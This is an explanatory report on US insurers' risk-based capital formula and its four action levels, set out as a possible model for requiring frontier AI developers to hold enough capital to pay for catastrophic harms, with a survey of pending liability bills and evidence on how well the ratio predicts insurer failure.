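# Insurer capital action levels as a model for AI developers' financial responsibility

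## Liability, ability to pay and capital triggers

Insurance regulators compare an insurer's capital, meaning its assets minus its debts, with the amount required for its risks. If capital falls too low relative to that requirement, the law requires the insurer to act, then the regulator, and at the lowest level the regulator takes over the company. US insurance law sets four such thresholds, known as action levels. A legislature could in principle set similar thresholds for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two questions are who would pay if one of these companies caused, for example, $50 billion of harm, and whether a regulator could act before the money ran out.

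Under present US law, an AI developer found liable for a disaster would pay until it had nothing left. The victims and their insurers would bear the rest of the loss, or taxpayers would if Congress chose to help. If the loss were $50 billion, a developer with $10 billion and no relevant insurance would cover a fifth of it and leave $40 billion to others. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, and argues that no AI firm could cover damages of that order alone.

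When a company loses its capital over several years, the losses show in its accounts, and a regulator with a threshold can step in before the money is gone. A catastrophe could take all of it at once, and a threshold that reacts to losses would then be triggered too late. A useful trigger for AI developers would have to react to rising risk while the accounts still look healthy.

### The judgment-proof problem

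A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award against it. This hurts victims, but it also changes how the company behaves before any accident, because a party that might cause harm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damages. The expected harm is $1 billion. The developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so it expects to pay 1% of that, or $100 million. The other $900 million of expected harm falls on people outside the company.

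A safety measure that halves the risk, to 0.5%, would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million. If the measure costs $200 million, a developer that looks only at its expected payments will turn it down.

The general model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident, *h* for the harm and *y* for the injurer's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, but an injurer whose assets are below the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It therefore stops spending on care when one more dollar would still prevent *h*/*y* dollars of expected harm, which is ten dollars for the developer above.

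The developer's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $80 million and a court would regard it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the measure reduces the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, so the developer does not adopt it. Under negligence, the measure removes the full $100 million of expected liability, so the developer adopts it. Shavell proves more generally that when a company's assets are less than the harm it could cause, its incentives to take care are stronger under negligence. Even then, the developer will not take reasonable care if doing so costs more than it expects to lose, which is $100 million here.

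Besides taking too little care, companies take on activities they should avoid. If the model would earn its developer $300 million and benefit nobody else, releasing it is profitable for the developer but costs society far more than it brings in. The developer also has little reason to insure. Full cover for $100 billion would cost $1 billion at a fair price, and nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses the developer would not otherwise have to pay.

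These results come from a model, and real companies have more to lose than their present assets. A developer that expects large profits later has a good reason to stay in business, and its managers may fear prosecution. But in Friedman's account, competition leads firms to underinvest in safety even where all of them would prefer to slow down, because a firm that moves money and computing power from capabilities to safety risks losing ground to rivals that do not. How far these forces offset each other is an empirical question.

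### Capital, required capital and action levels

Capital is the value of a company's assets minus what it owes, counted under a regulator's rules. A developer with $60 billion of data centres, chips, cash and other assets and $50 billion of liabilities has $10 billion of capital. A regulator may refuse to count assets that would fetch little in a forced sale, such as a model that nobody would dare to run after an accident. Capital also differs from investors' valuation of the company, which depends on expected future profits and would probably fall sharply when claims arrived.

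Required capital is the amount a formula or model gives for the company's risks. The capital ratio is the company's capital divided by its required capital. An action level is a value of that ratio below which the company or the regulator must or may take a specified step.

Suppose the formula sets the developer's required capital at $8 billion and the developer has $10 billion. Its ratio is 10/8, or 125%. If it loses $3 billion, the ratio falls to 7/8, or about 88%. If it loses nothing but trains a more dangerous model that raises its required capital to $14 billion, the ratio falls to 10/14, or about 71%. A law might require the company to file a recovery plan below 100% and let the regulator take control below 50%. Under these hypothetical thresholds, the developer would have to file a plan in both cases, and in the second it would have to do so before anything had gone wrong.

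That makes a ratio attractive for AI, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on the denominator, the required capital. Losses from AI catastrophes are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the total and averages from past data mislead. Car insurers can look up how often cars crash, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, so a capital requirement of $8 billion or $14 billion would rest largely on judgment. Even the numerator takes some work to calculate for a company that is not an insurer, as the accounts Anthropic published in 2026 illustrate.

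### Three goals for a capital rule

A legislature might adopt such a rule so that victims get paid, so that companies take fewer risks, or so that a regulator has grounds to act early. These goals call for different designs.

Insurance, a bond, a parent company guarantee or a public fund can compensate victims about equally well, provided the amount is large enough and somebody can collect it. Lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver the money. Shavell cites a survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out across the US tort system, and concludes that the best justification for rules on assets and insurance may be the incentives they create.

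Deterrence depends heavily on whose money is at stake. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The cover protects accident victims much better, but if the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its operators, the premium does not reflect the training, and the utility may spend less on it than it would with its own $200 million exposed. If the insurer can see the precautions and price them, compulsory cover improves care. The effect of compulsory cover on AI developers would therefore depend largely on whether an insurer could tell a careful laboratory from a careless one.

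Requiring firms to hold their own assets avoids this dulling effect but shuts some firms out. In the same paper, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are around $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could pay for the risk they impose and whose plants would be worth having. The 2005 paper shows that the best asset requirement is therefore lower than the full harm. It also notes that the best level is higher where firms can raise more capital, because the rule then excludes fewer of them. Frontier developers, which raise very large sums from investors, seem to be such firms, though none could raise enough to cover the harm from a pandemic.

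Neither of Shavell's models includes early action. In both, the state checks a party's assets once and decides whether to let it take part in the activity. Under action levels, a regulator measures capital repeatedly and gains powers as the capital ratio falls. For early action, the amount of capital matters less than whether the ratio falls before trouble comes and whether the regulator can then do anything useful. A rule could give good warning about a developer that holds far too little to pay for a catastrophe, or fail to react to a dangerous new model from a developer that holds a great deal.

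### What developers are liable for in December 2026

The capital required for liability depends on what courts would make a company pay, which can be much less than the harm. If the victims in the example above would win only one time in five, the developer's expected payment drops from $100 million to $20 million. If a law shielded the developer from all liability, its expected payment would be zero, and it would not have to hold any capital under a formula that counted only legal claims.

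No federal statute defines liability for AI catastrophes, so the starting point is state tort law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. In one of its examples, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. A court could plausibly find that company negligent. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities might also apply, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities. Product liability might apply if courts treat AI systems as products, but so far they have mostly declined to do that for software alone.

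A claim could still fail if the victim can't trace the injury to a particular developer's conduct, or if a court decides that misuse by a third party was unforeseeable or that enormous liability would be unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that damages beyond what a company can pay give it no further financial reason to take care. They think tort law works better alongside regulation than in place of it.

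The Trump administration nonetheless relies on liability law. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned developers that they must report incidents at once and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that present law may be too weak for this approach, and that few precedents settle how courts would divide responsibility between a model's developer and the customer who deployed it.

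Members of Congress have proposed to fill the gap, mostly by making lawsuits easier:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
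- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
- The AI LEAD Act would create federal product liability for AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn, in the summary given in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
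- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Senate leaders have been negotiating a broader bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the draft would override state AI laws. The missing text matters a good deal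 for required capital, because the duty would add to what a developer may have to pay if victims can enforce it in court, but would add almost nothing if only the government can enforce it, by blocking a model's release.

State law could move in either direction. In Illinois, OpenAI has backed a bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, as described in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The opposite approach is a model bill for state legislatures, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines by any one of these thresholds:

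- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness of 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage above $1 billion.

The casualty counts apply to a single event or to all of a developer's models over twelve months, and the property figure is a twelve-month total. Companies that developed the model at successive stages would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from whichever had money. A developer that released its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

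The Institute argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when the laboratory holds all the evidence. That is a serious point, and it weakens the advantage negligence has in Shavell's model, where courts can see how much care a company took. But making a company strictly liable does not ensure that it can pay. The bill would extend liability to a parent company that runs the laboratory day to day, but it expressly excludes passive investors and lenders, who supply much of the industry's money. If a developer with no such parent had $10 billion of capital, victims awarded $50 billion under this bill would still collect only about $10 billion, unless another developer in the chain could cover the rest.

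A regulator also cannot determine from the thresholds how much capital to require. A figure of $1 billion marks where catastrophic liability begins, but required capital depends on how far losses could exceed it.

### Duties to hold insurance, reserves or capital

Financial responsibility is a legal duty to show that one can pay for harm one may cause, through capital, insurance, a bond or a guarantee. As of December 2026, no enacted US law or pending bill is known to impose this duty on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. One could still exist, because state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years and such a clause could have gone unnoticed.

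The best-known measures follow the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has no clause on insurance, reserves or capital. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI up to June 2026, six of them state laws or bills. It finds that they share requirements to write and publish safety plans and to assess and mitigate risks, and that they often require security measures and incident reports too. California's statute, S.B. 53, limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), which is one fifty-thousandth of the harm in the opening example.

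Federal proposals have followed a similar pattern. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would require large developers to publish and follow risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for noncompliance (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte later introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Washington Examiner) describes as a measure on audits and transparency reports. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anthropic has also offered lawmakers its own draft. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that it would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk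 of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The article lists testing, publication and independent review as duties but does not mention money set aside for victims.

S. 8828, a New York State Senate bill on frontier developers, defines "department" as the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers.

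## US insurers: the four action levels and the ratio behind them

State governments regulate insurers in the United States, and for more than a century their main rule on capital was a fixed minimum. Every insurer in a state needed the same amount, regardless of its size or what it insured. A minimum of, say, $2 million is a lot for a company that insures a few hundred barns, but almost nothing for one that insures hospitals against malpractice. The states write common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble*, the drafters of the old statutes chose the minimums largely by judgment, and the amounts varied widely from state to state.

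A wave of failures discredited this approach. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* (2026) cites a count by Congress's auditors of 176 life and health insurers that became insolvent between 1975 and 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982. The NAIC responded with formulas that set required capital according to a company's size and risks. The life insurance formula took effect in 1993, the property and casualty formula in 1994 and the health formula in 1998. Property and casualty insurers cover legal liability and losses to homes, cars and businesses, including losses from natural disasters, so their formula is the closest of the three to what an AI developer would need.

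The formulas have legal force through a model act that the NAIC adopted in 1993 and the states then enacted with some variations. Sutherland Asbill & Brennan's *Supplemental Comments on Proposed Revisions to Forms S-3 and F-3* (2011), a law firm's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), includes the act's 2007 text and a chart of related laws or regulations in all fifty states. The act sets the thresholds and the regulator's powers, but the formulas are in separate instructions that the NAIC reviews every year, so regulators can update required capital without new votes in fifty legislatures.

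### From risks to required capital

The formula gives each kind of risk its own charge in dollars. Take an insurer with these charges, in millions:

- R0, insurance subsidiaries and commitments off the balance sheet: 10
- R1, bonds and other fixed-income investments: 20
- R2, stocks and similar investments: 30
- R3, money that reinsurers and others owe the insurer: 10
- R4, claims from past years that may cost more than expected: 80
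- R5, new policies that may turn out too cheap: 60
- Rcat, natural catastrophes: 50

The formula adds R0 outright. It squares the other six charges, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the sum:

R0 + √(R1² + R2² + R3² + R4² + R5² + Rcat²) = 10 + √13,900 = 127.9

A 3% add-on for operational risk, which covers problems such as bad management and failed systems, brings the total to $131.7 million. The add-on dates from 2018, according to BattleActs' *Odomirok.19 RBC*, a set of study notes for actuaries. Half of the total, or $65.9 million, is the authorized control level. An insurer's capital ratio is its capital divided by this level, so an insurer with a ratio of 200% holds capital equal to the formula's total.

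The seven charges add up to 260, roughly what an insurer would need if all the losses they cover occurred in the same year. The square root reflects an assumption that this won't happen, and it reduces the total before the add-on to less than half that amount. It also gives the biggest risks most of the weight. Raising R4 by 10 increases the total before the add-on by 7.0, compared with only 1.3 for the same increase in R3.

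This adjustment was not in the NAIC's first draft of 1991 but was added in the second in 1993. The actuary Feldblum describes the change in *NAIC Property/Casualty Insurance Company Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, a guide written two years after the formula took effect. The drafters then had to split investments into separate charges, because they assumed that losses on bonds and stocks would be independent. Assuming independence is debatable for an insurer in a financial crisis. It would be harder to defend for an AI developer, since one accident could lead to claims, drive away customers and reduce the value of its shares in other AI companies within the same week.

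### Where the charges come from

Most charges are a percentage of some figure in the insurer's accounts. According to NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Forecasting and Instructions* (2024), the sources of these percentages range from decades of claims data to educated guesses.

R0 mainly covers insurers that the company owns. For a wholly owned US insurer, the parent normally adds the subsidiary's own formula total or its carrying value in the parent's accounts, whichever is lower. R0 is added outside the parent's square root because the subsidiary's total has already been through one, and a second would discount the same risks twice. For off-balance-sheet commitments such as guarantees, the NAIC chose a factor of 1% "on a judgment basis".

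The R1 factors for investment-grade bonds come from a simulation of whether each bond defaults in each of five years, with probabilities that depend on the bond's rating and the state of the economy. The factors assume a portfolio with 802 issuers. An insurer whose bonds come from only ten issuers must hold 7.8 times the basic charge, because a single default would affect a much larger share of its portfolio.

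Studies of ordinary shares, which fall under R2, found that capital equal to 10% to 12% of the shares' value would cover about 95% of the greatest losses over one year. The NAIC set the factor at 15% to allow for a longer period. The original working group had no comparable default data for preferred shares. Feldblum recounts that the group assumed they were somewhat riskier than bonds and added two percentage points to most of the bond factors.

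The main item in R3 is money due from reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers. The formula increases each debt by 20% to allow for stress, subtracts what the insurer owes in return, and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the reinsurer's credit rating and any collateral. An unsecured debt of $100 million adds $1.9 million if the reinsurer has the top rating and $14.4 million if it has no rating.

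R4 and R5 cover underwriting, the business of pricing and paying claims, and make up about 55% of the industry's charges before the square root. R4 covers the risk that reserves, the money an insurer has set aside for claims on past events, will fall short. For example, a court may award more than the insurer expected. The NAIC looks at how far reserves have fallen short in the past in each of 19 lines of business. The NAIC's *Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2025) lists a factor of 0.137 for physical damage to cars and 1.226 for products liability. On $100 million of reserves, that means $13.7 million of capital for car damage and $122.6 million for products liability, before a discount for the interest the insurer earns until it pays the claims.

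The products liability factor was 0.802 in 2023, so it rose by half in two years, and would have risen further if the regulators had not capped it. It rose this much even though insurers have been paying products liability claims for decades, so a factor for AI liability would probably vary a good deal more.

The formula also adjusts the industry factor for how well the insurer's own reserves have held up compared with the industry's, then averages the adjusted and unadjusted factors. An insurer that spreads its reserves over many lines of business gets a discount, and the maximum discount recently rose from 30% to 65%, according to NAIC's *Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2026). The maximum discount for premiums is now 45%.

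R5 covers the risk that this year's policies turn out badly. The 2025 factors put products liability claims in that case at 119.4% of premiums, which a reduction for investment income brings down to 95.6%. If the insurer also spends 30% of premiums on running the business, its total costs are 125.6% of premiums. It needs capital to cover the excess, which is $25.6 million on premiums of $100 million.

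Fast growth adds to both R4 and R5, because studies have found that rapidly growing insurers tend to underestimate their claims by more than other insurers do. The formula averages premium growth over three years, capping each year at 40%, and applies a charge to any growth above 10%. A new company is assumed to grow at 40%, which adds 13.5% of its reserves to R4 and 6.75% of its premiums to R5. The charge applies even if none of the insurer's policies has gone wrong yet.

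### The catastrophe charge

Rcat is the part of the formula most relevant to AI, because an insurer's past accounts are a poor guide to losses from the next great earthquake. The insurer instead uses a computer model to estimate what hurricanes or earthquakes would do to the properties it covers. It reports the losses in the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500, but the formula uses only the 1-in-100 figure. The insurer needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of that loss that it would bear itself, plus 1.8 cents for each dollar that it expects reinsurers to pay.

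Most insurers can choose among a few commercial models on an approved list. An insurer that wants to use its own model needs written permission from its regulator. It has to show that it already relies on the model to run its business, has validated it and has people with the right experience working on it. It also has to compare the results with those of an approved model and explain the differences. It must resubmit these documents at least every five years. It can't go back to a commercial model without the regulator's agreement, which makes it harder to pick whichever model gives the lowest number.

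The NAIC has been slow to add new perils to the charge. Insurers reported their modelled wildfire losses for information only until March 2026, when the regulators voted to include them after comparing the models with a 2022 assessment and finding that the outputs had become more consistent. Severe thunderstorms were still for information only in the 2024 instructions. A regulator of AI developers could also collect estimates for some years before requiring capital for them, but a catastrophe could happen before the requirement took effect.

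The formula's risk charges use different probabilities and time horizons. The stock factor started from a 95% standard over one year, the bond factors use a five-year horizon, and the catastrophe charge is based on the worst year in 100. European insurers, by contrast, have a capital requirement set at one stated percentile. In June 2026 the NAIC adopted a principle of "equal capital for equal risk", under which safety levels and time horizons should be consistent unless the businesses differ substantially. In the same set of principles, the NAIC acknowledges that regulators must rely on expert judgment and proxies, in some cases heavily.

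### What happens at each level

The model act sets the levels as multiples of the authorized control level. For the insurer above, they are:

| Level | Capital ratio | Capital ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Company action level | 200% | 131.7 |
| Regulatory action level | 150% | 98.8 |
| Authorized control level | 100% | 65.9 |
| Mandatory control level | 70% | 46.1 |

By March 1, each insurer must report these levels to its home state's regulator, usually called the commissioner, using figures from the end of the previous year. In the cases below, the insurer's risks stay the same and only its capital changes.

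With capital of $140 million, the ratio is about 212%. The insurer is above all four levels, but it is still subject to a trend test because its ratio is below 300%. It would need about $198 million of capital to avoid the test. The test is meant to identify companies that have enough capital now but are on course to lose it. Health insurers trigger it if claims and expenses exceed 105% of premiums, according to exam notes from The Infinite Actuary. Property and casualty insurers have their own version in the NAIC's instructions. For life insurers, the test stopped at 250% in the 2007 act, but current laws such as Minnesota Statutes' *Company Action Level Event* extend it to 300%. An insurer that triggers the test must do everything required of a company with a ratio between 150% and 200%.

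With $110 million, the ratio is 167%, and the insurer has 45 days to send the commissioner a plan. The plan must explain what caused the shortfall, propose a remedy, and describe problems in the business, such as fast growth or "extraordinary exposure to risk". It must also forecast the company's results for the current year and at least four more, both with and without the remedy, and show how much the forecasts depend on their main assumptions. The commissioner has 60 days to accept or reject the plan. If the commissioner rejects it, the insurer has another 45 days to revise the plan. The commissioner may also treat the rejection as a regulatory action level event, which moves the company down a level.

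With $80 million, the ratio is 121%. The insurer must still file a plan within 45 days, but the commissioner must now examine its assets, liabilities and operations, and then order corrective actions. Under the act, the commissioner decides what the order requires and may hire actuaries and investment experts at the insurer's expense.

With $60 million, the ratio is 91%. The commissioner can either do everything required at the previous level or take control of the company, if the commissioner considers this best for its policyholders, its creditors and the public. The low ratio alone is sufficient legal grounds for taking control, so the commissioner doesn't have to prove that the insurer is insolvent or badly run.

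With $40 million, the ratio is 61%, and the commissioner must put the insurer under regulatory control. The act allows two exceptions. The commissioner may wait for up to 90 days if the insurer can reasonably be expected to get back above 70% in that time, for example because an investor is about to put in money. A property and casualty insurer that has stopped selling policies and is only paying off old claims (a run-off) may carry on under supervision.

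At this point the insurer still has $40 million more in assets than it owes, at least on paper. The lowest level is set well above zero so that a failing insurer still has this kind of surplus when it gets there. In a receivership, where a regulator or its appointee legally takes over a failing firm, policyholders generally get paid before other general creditors. Sutherland Asbill & Brennan point out that the regulator can also stop the company from selling new policies and transfer existing ones to stronger insurers. It is less clear what a receiver would do with an AI developer. It could stop training new models, but it couldn't transfer the risk from already released models to a healthier company.

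### How fast the levels work

The whole process is rather slow, despite deadlines that look tight. If an insurer reports a ratio of 167% on March 1, its plan is due on April 15 and the commissioner's answer by June 14. A revised plan could arrive on July 29, seven months after the date of the figures. Because the ratio is measured annually, an insurer that fell below 200% in January 2026 would not have to report it under the act until March 2027. Commissioners can act sooner under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

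An annual ratio is probably good enough for claims that develop over years. But a frontier developer can train and release several models in a year, so the ratio could easily miss a dangerous one.

The ratio can still give warning before a loss. Suppose the insurer with $140 million sells many more policies on the Florida coast, and its catastrophe charge doubles from $50 million to $100 million. The authorized control level rises from $65.9 million to $80.5 million, and the ratio falls from 212% to 174%. The insurer must now submit a plan to the commissioner, even though no hurricane has struck and it has lost no money.

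A company can also drop to a lower level through its own conduct, even if its capital hasn't changed. An insurer drops to the regulatory action level if it misses the March 1 filing deadline without a satisfactory explanation and doesn't file within ten more days. The same happens if it fails to submit a plan on time or departs from the plan in a way that seriously harms its recovery. An insurer that doesn't respond satisfactorily to a corrective order drops to the authorized control level, where the commissioner may take it over. These rules remove most of the benefit of withholding bad numbers. They seem easy to transfer to AI developers, since a missed filing is much easier to establish than a one-in-a-hundred-year loss.

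### Why discretion shrinks

The insurer has less choice as the ratio falls. Below 200%, it proposes its own remedy. Below 150%, the commissioner gives it orders. Below 100%, the commissioner may take control of the business, and below 70%, the commissioner must do so.

The formula is crude, which is one reason to allow discretion near the top of the scale. Its factors reflect an average company, which no insurer matches exactly, so the NAIC expects the response to differ for each insurer. A ratio of 180% may come from a quirk in the formula, in which case the company has only had to write an unnecessary plan. Seizing a sound insurer would do far more harm, but a ratio of 61% is much harder to explain as a quirk.

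Waiting also becomes more dangerous as capital runs out, because the insurer becomes nearly judgment-proof and its owners may prefer a gamble that could save the company. A commissioner may still be tempted to delay, since a takeover is public and disruptive and the insurer may recover. Making control compulsory at 70% limits that temptation, though the rule alone doesn't show how promptly commissioners have acted in practice.

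The act also protects the insurance department and its staff from lawsuits over what they do under it. If the commissioner in an insurer's home state fails to demand a plan, another state where the insurer does business can demand one, and can stop the insurer from selling new policies there if it refuses.

Insurers can challenge a decision at a confidential hearing within the insurance department. They have five days to request one, and the commissioner must schedule it for 10 to 30 days after the request. The grounds include a correction to the insurer's report, a corrective order, and a finding that the insurer has not followed its plan. An insurer whose own report shows the shortfall can't use a hearing to argue that the formula misjudges its condition. The act ties the consequences directly to the reported figure, and the instructions allow companies to attach a written explanation but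 not to modify the formula.

This is a large part of why the system is quick to apply, and it depends on a formula that insurers broadly accept. An AI developer facing a takeover because of a contested estimate of catastrophic risk would have strong reasons to challenge the estimate in court.

### Secret ratios and the problem with rankings

The act prohibits insurers, agents and brokers from publishing statements about an insurer's risk-based capital levels, in advertisements or elsewhere. The only exception lets an insurer rebut a materially false written statement. Reports and plans held by the regulator are confidential, and people suing the insurer can't obtain them from the regulator or use them as evidence, except for figures that must appear in the public annual statement. In 2005 an Illinois appeals court commented that the state's version of the act protects the contents of a plan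 but not the fact that one exists, though the court had no jurisdiction to decide the point.

The act also bars regulators from using the reports to set insurance prices, which matters when an insurer cites weak capital to justify higher rates. In April 2025, Ryan Mellino submitted Feldblum's paper and a list of states with the model act to California's commissioner, in support of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's motion to exclude testimony from State Farm General's rate case (*Declaration of Ryan Mellino in Support of Consumer Watchdog's Motion to Exclude*, 2025).

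The act's stated reason for the publication ban is that comparisons between insurers would mislead. The formula identifies when an insurer has too little capital, and is much less informative about companies well above that point. If a cautious insurer sets aside more for future claims, its capital and ratio fall, although its policyholders are safer. A dividend, a merger or a new version of the formula can also change the ratio. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* (2026), a marked-up draft, shows a deleted warning that a company at 600% isn't necessarily stronger than one at 400%.

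Insurers like to quote the ratio anyway. Sutherland Asbill & Brennan, writing for insurance companies, asked the SEC to accept a ratio of 400% instead of a credit rating as a condition for registering certain products on a simpler form. The firm argued that most insurers that want to look financially strong aim for about that level. In its revised preamble of June 2026, the NAIC now accepts that insurers may disclose some of this information to investors, lenders and rating agencies where state law permits, and asks insurers to explain the information's limits. The regulators discussed whether an executive on an earnings call could describe a ratio of 440% as "significantly" above the company's target, but left the question open.

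Keeping the ratio secret is harder to justify for AI developers than for insurers. A regulator protects an insurer's customers, and a guaranty association pays their claims, up to certain limits, if the company fails. People whom a frontier model might injure have neither, and many of them will never have been the developer's customers. Publishing the ratio would at least let them and their insurers see how much money is available to pay claims, but it would also encourage people to mistake a high ratio for proof of safety.

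The act urges insurers to hold more capital than the formula requires, because the formula measures some risks only partly and misses others. This guidance mattered in Kansas, where the state's commissioner, Praeger, blocked Anthem's purchase of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas, partly out of concern that the deal would drastically reduce the Kansas insurer's capital. Opponents of the decision replied that the insurer would still meet the statutory minimum, but in 2003 the court sided with Praeger, noting that the statute warns against treating the minimum as good business practice.

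## US insurers: what the action levels caught and missed

Few US insurers are below an action level at any one time. In the latest year of an NAIC table on property and casualty insurers, 26 of 2,326 companies (1.1%) were below one. That count excludes risk retention groups, which are liability insurers owned by the businesses they cover. Of these groups, 16 of 249 (6.4%) were below an action level. If AI developers set up a joint insurer, it would probably look more like a risk retention group than a large commercial insurer.

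Of the 26 companies, eight were at the company action level, four at the regulatory action level, three at the authorized control level and eleven at the mandatory control level. The system is meant to act early, yet the lowest level had the most companies. Over the table's six years, 73 of the 171 cases were at that level. A company is counted again each year it stays below a level, so some of these cases are probably insurers paying off their last claims under supervision. But the pattern would also arise if insurers often lost their capital too quickly for an annual ratio to show it, or long before they reported the loss.

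### How well the ratio predicts failure

A test for weak insurers can miss a company that later fails, or raise a false alarm about a sound one. A higher threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

*Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance* (Cummins, Harrington and Klein, 1995) used accounts from 1989 to 1991 to compare insurers that later failed with insurers that survived until at least September 1993. Fewer than half of the failed insurers had previously had capital ratios low enough to call for company or regulatory action under the proposed levels. The capital formula was noticeably worse at predicting the failure of large insurers, whose failures cost the most. Its charge for reserves made up half of the industry's required capital but had almost no predictive power.

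Cummins, Grace and Phillips (1998), in *Regulatory Solvency Prediction in Property-Liability Insurance*, replaced the legal thresholds with a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10% of sound insurers. They then counted the failures it missed over the next three years. With 1990 accounts, it missed 31 of 44 failures, or 70.5%. The share missed fell to about 55% with 1991 accounts and about 30% with 1992 accounts.

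In the 1990 sample, a regulator using this cutoff would have caught 13 failing insurers and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 244 sound ones. The sample contained all the failures with usable accounts but only a fraction of the sound companies. Across the roughly 1,200 companies for which the NAIC calculated ratios at the time, the same cutoff would have wrongly flagged more than 100 sound ones.

The NAIC has raised the legal thresholds since then. The authorized control level was 40% of the formula's total in 1994, 45% in 1995 and 50% afterwards. An insurer with $120 million of capital and a formula total of $131.7 million would have had a ratio of 228% in 1994 and would have a ratio of 182% today. The change catches more weak insurers, but it can't make the ratio better at distinguishing them from sound ones.

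Regulators also had a broader screening system called FAST (Financial Analysis and Surveillance Tracking), which adds up scores for about 30 ratios from an insurer's accounts. The NAIC keeps the scores secret and can change them, partly because critics alleged that insurers had gamed an older system with twelve ratios and published ranges. Grace, Harrington and Klein (1998), in *Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance*, found that FAST identified more of the weak insurers than the capital ratio did at the same false-alarm rate.

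Some of that advantage was hindsight, since the NAIC had set the scores after seeing which companies failed in 1993. Cummins, Grace and Phillips therefore repeated the comparison using only the 19 FAST ratios that had stayed the same throughout. FAST was still more accurate, and adding the capital ratio to it did not improve the predictions, although Grace and colleagues had found limited evidence that it did. *Capital Adequacy in Insurance and Reinsurance* (Harrington 2005) describes a test on 21 failed insurers and 46 that the NAIC considered troubled, in which the capital ratio was not much more accurate than a far cruder measure, capital divided by premiums.

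Cummins, Grace and Phillips simulated each insurer's cash flows over 20 years under seven scenarios with different claims, investment losses and interest rates, assuming that the company stopped selling policies after 18 months. Adding the results to the capital ratio and FAST improved the predictions in most comparisons, although the capital ratio alone predicted failures better than the simulation alone on the 1992 accounts. The researchers based their scenarios on actuarial and financial theory and did not tune them to past failures. A regulator of AI developers would have to do the same, because it would have no past failures to use.

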